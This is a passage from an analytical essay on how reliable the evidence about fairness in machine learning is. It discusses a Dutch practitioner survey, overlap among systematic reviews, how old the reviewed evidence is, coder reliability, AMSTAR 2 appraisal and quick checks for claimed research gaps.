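Altamirano, Portegies and Ghebreab (2026), in *From Awareness to Action*, surveyed Dutch researchers who work on machine learning and public health about how they deal with fairness. They consulted four experts to design the online survey, ran it from February to August 2025, and received 73 valid responses. The largest groups were data scientists (23) and public health researchers (21), and most respondents worked at universities, hospitals or government bodies. The questions covered respondents' understanding of fairness, their training, their usual checks for bias and what they had done in one project.

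| Answer | Respondents out of 73 |
|---|---|
| Their group checks results for underrepresented people | 49 |
| Their group discusses bias informally | 38 |
| Their group uses fairness metrics or similar statistical methods | 10 |
| Their project defined fairness minimally or not at all | 42 |
| Their project did little or nothing to evaluate and reduce bias | 53 |
| They have little or no continuing monitoring of fairness or training on bias | 59 |
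| Their organisation has no training programme on fairness | 37 |

Altamirano and colleagues write that only 11% of respondents reported moderate or stronger monitoring, but their table gives 14 of 73, or 19%. Both figures are low, yet when respondents were asked about a hypothetical health app that gave poorer neighbourhoods fewer recommendations, 65 of the 72 who answered said they would accept some loss of accuracy to make access equal.

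Altamirano and colleagues treat the results as exploratory. They advertised the survey beyond the 105 people they invited personally, so nobody can calculate a response rate. People interested in fairness may have been more likely to reply, in which case actual use is lower. But many of the 49 who checked results for underrepresented people may have compared a model's performance between groups, which some medical reviewers would count as using a fairness metric.

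The survey can't settle the main disagreement because its questions covered obstacles to machine learning in general, not why respondents hadn't used fairness methods. The most common answers were problems with sharing data (52) and getting good data (50). The lack of training suggests that many respondents had never learned the methods, rather than tried them and found them unsuitable. Altamirano and colleagues also cite a 2023 survey by Vorisek and colleagues, in which AI developers blamed a lack of fair data, guidelines and expertise. Practitioners' complaints about toolkits and the lack of tests on new patients could mean either that the methods ignore how people work or that nobody paid for the work of introducing them.

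Evidence from courts is more favourable to the critics. Selbst and colleagues cite research by Christin and by Stevenson to argue that judges do not follow risk scores consistently. Green cites Stevenson's work to argue that introducing the scores has not reliably reduced crime. Good predictions on old records therefore did not guarantee good results in court. However, this research concerned risk scores in general and did not test whether a fairness method worked as intended.

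### Evidence that would change minds

A trial could test this more directly. Researchers might recruit 60 hospitals that use the same model and give 20 of them a published mitigation method with its usual documentation. Another 20 would receive the method and a small team to study how staff use the model and adapt the method to fit. The last 20 would receive only the team, which could change procedures but not the model. The researchers would compare how far the gap in care between groups of patients narrowed in each set of hospitals.

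If the method worked as well alone as with the team, defenders of specialisation would have strong evidence that engineers can leave the social questions to others. If it worked only with the team, the critics would be right about this kind of result, and engineers would have reason to involve such people earlier. If the team did as well without the method, the hospitals would not have needed a technical remedy.

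A narrower gap might not persuade Green, who objects partly to the decisions themselves. The claim that risk scores hold back reform needs a different test. Researchers could, for example, compare places that adopted scores with similar places that did not, tracking for several years how many people each jailed before trial and what other reforms it passed. If the places with scores jailed fewer people and reformed just as quickly, Green's claim would look weak. If their reforms stalled, even an accurate score that satisfied the usual metrics would have done serious harm that an evaluation of the score alone would not have shown.

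## How much weight the reviews can bear

Until somebody runs such tests, readers have to judge the field largely from its reviews. Many reviewers agree, for instance, that researchers rely on a few old datasets and seldom try fairness methods in real use. This agreement is strong evidence only if the reviewers searched recently, handled what they found with care and worked from different papers, since ten reviews of the same papers may provide little more evidence than one.

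### Reviews that share papers

Medical researchers face this problem when they review other reviews, because one trial can appear in several of them. *Managing overlap of primary study results across systematic reviews* (Lunny, Pieper and colleagues, 2021) explains that counting a study repeatedly gives it too much weight and makes the evidence look more precise than it is.

Pieper, Antoine and colleagues (2014), in *Systematic review finds overlapping reviews were not mentioned in every other overview*, introduced a measure of overlap called the corrected covered area. If N is the total number of inclusions across all the reviews, r the number of distinct papers and c the number of reviews, then

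corrected covered area = (N − r) / (rc − r).

The numerator counts every appearance of a paper after its first. The denominator is what that count would be if every review included every paper. The result ranges from 0%, when the reviews share no papers, to 100%, when they all include the same papers. Pieper and colleagues call overlap of up to 5% slight, 6–10% moderate, 11–15% high and more than 15% very high.

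Suppose three reviews cover 100 distinct papers, or 135 counting repeats. Their overlap is (135 − 100)/(3 × 100 − 100), or 17.5%, which is very high on this scale. But at least 65 of the 100 papers appear in only one review, so reviews with very high overlap can still contain plenty of separate evidence.

The early technical surveys seem to overlap even more. Hort and colleagues started from four of them, which together supplied 164 mitigation methods but only 100 distinct publications. If each method counts as one publication, the overlap is (164 − 100)/(400 − 100), or about 21%. Similar complaints about mitigation research in these surveys are therefore partly based on the same papers.

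A single overlap figure for a whole set of reviews can mislead. In an example from Pieper and colleagues, three reviews include the same five studies and a fourth includes 50 others, yet the overlap is only 6.1%. Lenders and Oloo's 1,570 papers would hide overlap among smaller fairness reviews in the same way, so it is better to compare reviews in pairs as well.

Overlap can also be concentrated in one topic. Suppose three reviews cover 50 papers each and all share two, which are the only papers on disability in any of them. Their overall overlap is 1.4%, but their overlap on disability is 100%, so their agreement about that topic counts as one piece of evidence. *Harnessing AI in prosthodontics and implant dentistry*, which covers 11 reviews, deals with this by measuring overlap for separate clinical tasks as well as overall.

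A reader can sometimes roughly subtract the overlap between reviews. In both *Towards Clinical AI Fairness* and Liu and colleagues' later review, about 3% of the papers on group fairness compared calibration, but the second search probably found most of the first review's papers. If it found all of them, about five of the roughly 165 additional papers compared calibration, which is also about 3%. So the additional papers seem to support the earlier finding.

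Reviewers can also count evidence twice by treating other reviews as primary studies. Pagano and colleagues accepted review articles, and their 45 papers include Mehrabi and colleagues' survey. They repeat its list of 23 types of bias, so the list in both reviews is the same classification. Dolata and colleagues also included 30 papers that mainly review literature. This matters less because they were studying how people write about fairness, and reviewers make assumptions too.

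Many reviewers don't check for overlap. Of the 60 medical reviews of reviews that Pieper and colleagues examined, 28 didn't mention it and another six only noted that it was a problem. Even low overlap wouldn't prove that two reviews are independent, since two teams can read entirely different papers and still agree because they searched with the same engineering vocabulary.

### How old the evidence is

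A review's evidence can be older than its publication date suggests, and the gap is often largest for reviews of reviews. *AI Quality Standards in Health Care* (Kuziemsky, 2024) covered reviews published from 2020 to 2022, and *Bias in Machine Learning Models in Healthcare* (Oni, Rielage and colleagues, 2026) covered reviews published from January 2022 to June 2025.

| Review | Latest work it could include | Published |
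|---|---|---|
| Dolata and colleagues | December 2020 | 2021 |
| Pagano and colleagues | Early 2022 | 2023 |
| Kuziemsky | December 2022 | 2024 |
| Rountree and colleagues | November 2023 | 2025 |
| Barr and colleagues | Early March 2024 | 2024 |
| Liu and colleagues | September 2024 | 2025 |
| Matos and colleagues | October 2024 | 2026 |
| Oni and colleagues | June 2025 | 2026 |

The primary studies are older than the reviews that cover them. A review published in January 2022 must have relied on a search from 2021 or earlier, so a 2026 review of reviews that includes it relies partly on evidence at least four years old. Preprints, such as the one Pagano and colleagues released in 2022, make reviews available slightly sooner.

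The delay matters more for some findings than for others. The proof that popular metrics conflict will not go out of date, and habits such as testing on the Adult dataset change slowly. Findings about language models go out of date much faster. Dolata and colleagues and Pagano and colleagues finished their searches before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the absence of chatbots from their papers is not evidence that researchers neglected them. Kuziemsky notes that the health care reviews from 2020 to 2022 contained no studies of large language models, because such studies became common only later.

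Even the newer searches may be too old. If the number of papers on a subject doubles every year, a review whose search ended two years ago covers at most a quarter of what now exists. Liu and colleagues found that nobody had applied post-processing to a generative model, but that finding dates from September 2024, so a hospital that needs such a method should search again before concluding that there isn't one.

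Older reviews can also omit problems that have appeared since they were published. For example, a chatbot that drafts references for job applicants might describe men as brilliant and women as reliable. Metrics that compare yes-or-no decisions across groups don't apply here, because the chatbot makes no such decisions. Reviews that covered only classification therefore don't show how well researchers measure this kind of bias.

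### Totals, coders and languages

Several reviews contain numbers that don't add up. The preprint by Dolata and colleagues reports 310 articles in its abstract but 280 in its appendix. The 280 is better supported, because the two samples and the counts by research method both add up to it. If the other 30 articles exist, the technical share could be anywhere from 68% (if all 30 are social) to 77% (if all are technical), rather than 75%. Technical papers are a large majority of the collection either way, so this discrepancy matters little.

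Kuziemsky reports that 35 reviews met the inclusion criteria but gives quality ratings for only 33: 17 high, 14 moderate and two poor. Removing the two poor reviews leaves 31 rated ones, but the synthesis covers 33, so two apparently have no rating. The main result is that 13 of the 33 reviews (39%) applied a quality standard. Without the two unrated reviews, the share would be between 35% and 42%, which would not change the conclusion.

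One person did most of the coding in the review by Dolata and colleagues. This is harder to correct for because, without a second set of labels to compare, readers can't tell how often another careful person would have disagreed.

The percentage of papers on which two coders agree is not enough to show that their labels are reliable, because some agreement happens by chance. If each coder labels 75% of papers as technical, they will agree by chance on 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, of them. If they actually agree on 80%, Cohen's kappa, a common measure that corrects for chance, is (0.80 − 0.625)/(1 − 0.625), or about 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Dolata and colleagues report no such score, but they partly make up for this by publishing the label they gave every article, so anyone who doubts the labels can redo them.

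A protocol sets out a review's methods before the search begins. Without one, reviewers can change the question or the rules after seeing what they found. Pagano and colleagues settled their two research questions with eleven experts in advance, then designed a new search using the first 99 articles. Valença and de Souza Santos dropped their question about metrics for the human sciences when it didn't fit the articles. Both teams disclosed these changes and may have had good reasons for them. A dated, public protocol would let readers see which choices the reviewers made before they had results.

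Restricting searches to English distorts some reported gaps more than others. Kuziemsky accepted only reviews in English, as did Oni and colleagues, and Starke and colleagues accepted only English-language studies of public opinion. The restriction probably has little effect on claims about how engineers test their methods, since the main machine learning conferences publish in English. It matters much more for a claim that Latin America or East Asia has produced little research, because the reviewer may have missed articles in Portuguese or Chinese.

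### What AMSTAR 2 asks

PRISMA covers how reviewers report their work, so judging how well they did it requires a different checklist. Shea, Reeves and colleagues (2017) provide one, *AMSTAR 2*, for systematic reviews of health care treatments. They consider seven of its 16 questions critical.

| Part of the review | Critical questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Did the reviewers fix their methods in advance? | Did they define the patients, treatment, comparison and outcome? Did they explain which study designs they accepted? |
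| Finding studies | Was the search comprehensive? Did they list the studies they excluded, with reasons? | Did two people select the studies? Did two people extract the data? |
| Describing studies | None | Did they describe the studies in enough detail? Did they report who funded them? |
| Judging studies | Did they assess each study's risk of bias properly? Did they allow for it when interpreting the results? | Did they examine how it affected any pooled result? |
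| Combining results | Were the statistical methods suitable? Did they consider whether unpublished studies would change the answer? | Did they explain why results differed? |
| The reviewers themselves | None | Did they declare conflicts of interest? |

"Risk of bias" here means the chance that a study's design has pushed its result in one direction, not unfairness to a group. If a review lacks the information needed to answer a question, the answer is "no". Shea and colleagues advise against adding up the answers. In a total, good descriptions of the studies could make up for a very poor search. Instead, as *What is the volume, quality and characteristics of evidence* explains, a review with one critical flaw is rated "low" and a review with more than one is rated "critically low".

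*Urinary Incontinence in Women Athletes* rated 12 of 14 reviews as critically low and the other two as low. None of the 14 gave a list of excluded studies with reasons. *Artificial intelligence–enhanced microsurgical training* rated three earlier reviews in its field, two as critically low and one as low, and found the same omission in all three. It also rated itself and found no faults, which is a good reason to have outsiders make such ratings.

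Shea and colleagues did not design their checklist for scoping reviews, so a poor rating on it would be unfair to many fairness reviews. Its questions about treatments and pooled effects make little sense for a count of papers, but its questions about planning, searching and exclusions still apply. For example, readers of Chen and colleagues' review need to know that it left out qualitative studies.

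Assessing each study's quality is also useful, though fairness reviewers seldom do anything like it. Those who count papers on bias mitigation usually give a careless experiment the same weight as a careful one. Hort and colleagues come closer to the practice in medical reviews, because they recorded how many datasets, metrics and data splits each publication used.

### Reviews of reviews in health care

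Oni and colleagues screened 729 abstracts and kept 60 reviews of machine learning in health care that had used a standard tool to assess risk of bias in the studies they covered. Among the most common faults were a lack of external validation (testing a model on patients from somewhere else), samples that were too small, poor handling of missing data and problems in how researchers selected patients; algorithmic bias came last on the list.

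This does not mean that unfair models are a minor problem in medicine. Of the 60 reviews, 33 relied on the assessment tool PROBAST and 17 on QUADAS-2, and reviewers mostly find the faults that their tools are designed to detect. Both tools were made to judge whether a study's estimate of accuracy can be trusted, so a study can pass even if its model works badly for one group. Oni and colleagues accepted only reviews that followed PRISMA, so the typical review is probably worse than those they describe.

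Kuziemsky's team studied a looser set of reviews and found that 20 of the 33 had not applied a quality standard. After removing duplicates, the team took every tenth original study from the reviews and searched the full text for such standards. Only 25 of 178 (14%) mentioned using or needing one. Even this figure is too high, because the team counted privacy law and standard drug vocabularies as standards, and neither shows that an experiment was sound. Reviewers who want to know whether the studies are good usually have to appraise them from scratch.

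In *Bridging the gap*, Yankam (2026) argues that the usual review methods suit machine learning badly, even when reviewers follow them. A drug has the same composition in every trial, so averaging the trials tells a doctor something about that drug. But a model's performance depends on the data, and its owner can retrain it at any time. For example, hundreds of American hospitals used one model to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did little better than chance when outsiders tested it in a new setting, and its developers then retrained it on newer records. Two studies that appear to test the same model may therefore have tested different versions, in which case the average of their results describes neither version.

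Yankam proposes that reviewers average results only if at least a quarter of the studies tested their models on outside data, and otherwise just describe the results. The concern is reasonable, because accuracy scores can fall sharply on new patients, but the threshold looks arbitrary. If only ten of 50 studies had good outside tests, a reviewer could still average those ten and describe the rest separately.

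Yankam's evidence is fairly weak by the standards in this section. The article is, by its own description, a narrative review without a registered protocol, and it cites a paper on labels that explain models to clinicians as support for a claim about comparisons of sepsis models. These weaknesses don't undermine the argument about retraining, because it depends on how models work rather than on how many papers support it.

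A fairness result may not hold for another version of the model or another dataset. If a hospital's model has equal true positive rates one year and the vendor retrains it the next, the old result no longer describes what patients get. Averaging a mitigation method's effects across Adult, COMPAS and a set of chest X-rays would also be uninformative, since the method may help on one and do harm on another. Reviewers should record the model version and data behind each result, but many primary studies omit this information.

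### Checks for a claimed gap

Someone who reads that a subject lacks research can test the claim in an hour or two:

- Find the date of the last search and look for newer papers, especially if the subject is language models.
- Search again using the words of another discipline. A single good study is enough to disprove "nobody has studied this".
- Read the exclusion rules and ask whether the reviewers would have kept the missing kind of study if they had found it.
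- If several reviews report the same gap, compare their lists of papers on that subject and check whether one review includes another.
- Where totals disagree, recalculate the main result with the least favourable figure.
- Read five of the papers and code them without looking at the reviewers' labels. If two or three come out differently, treat the percentages as rough.
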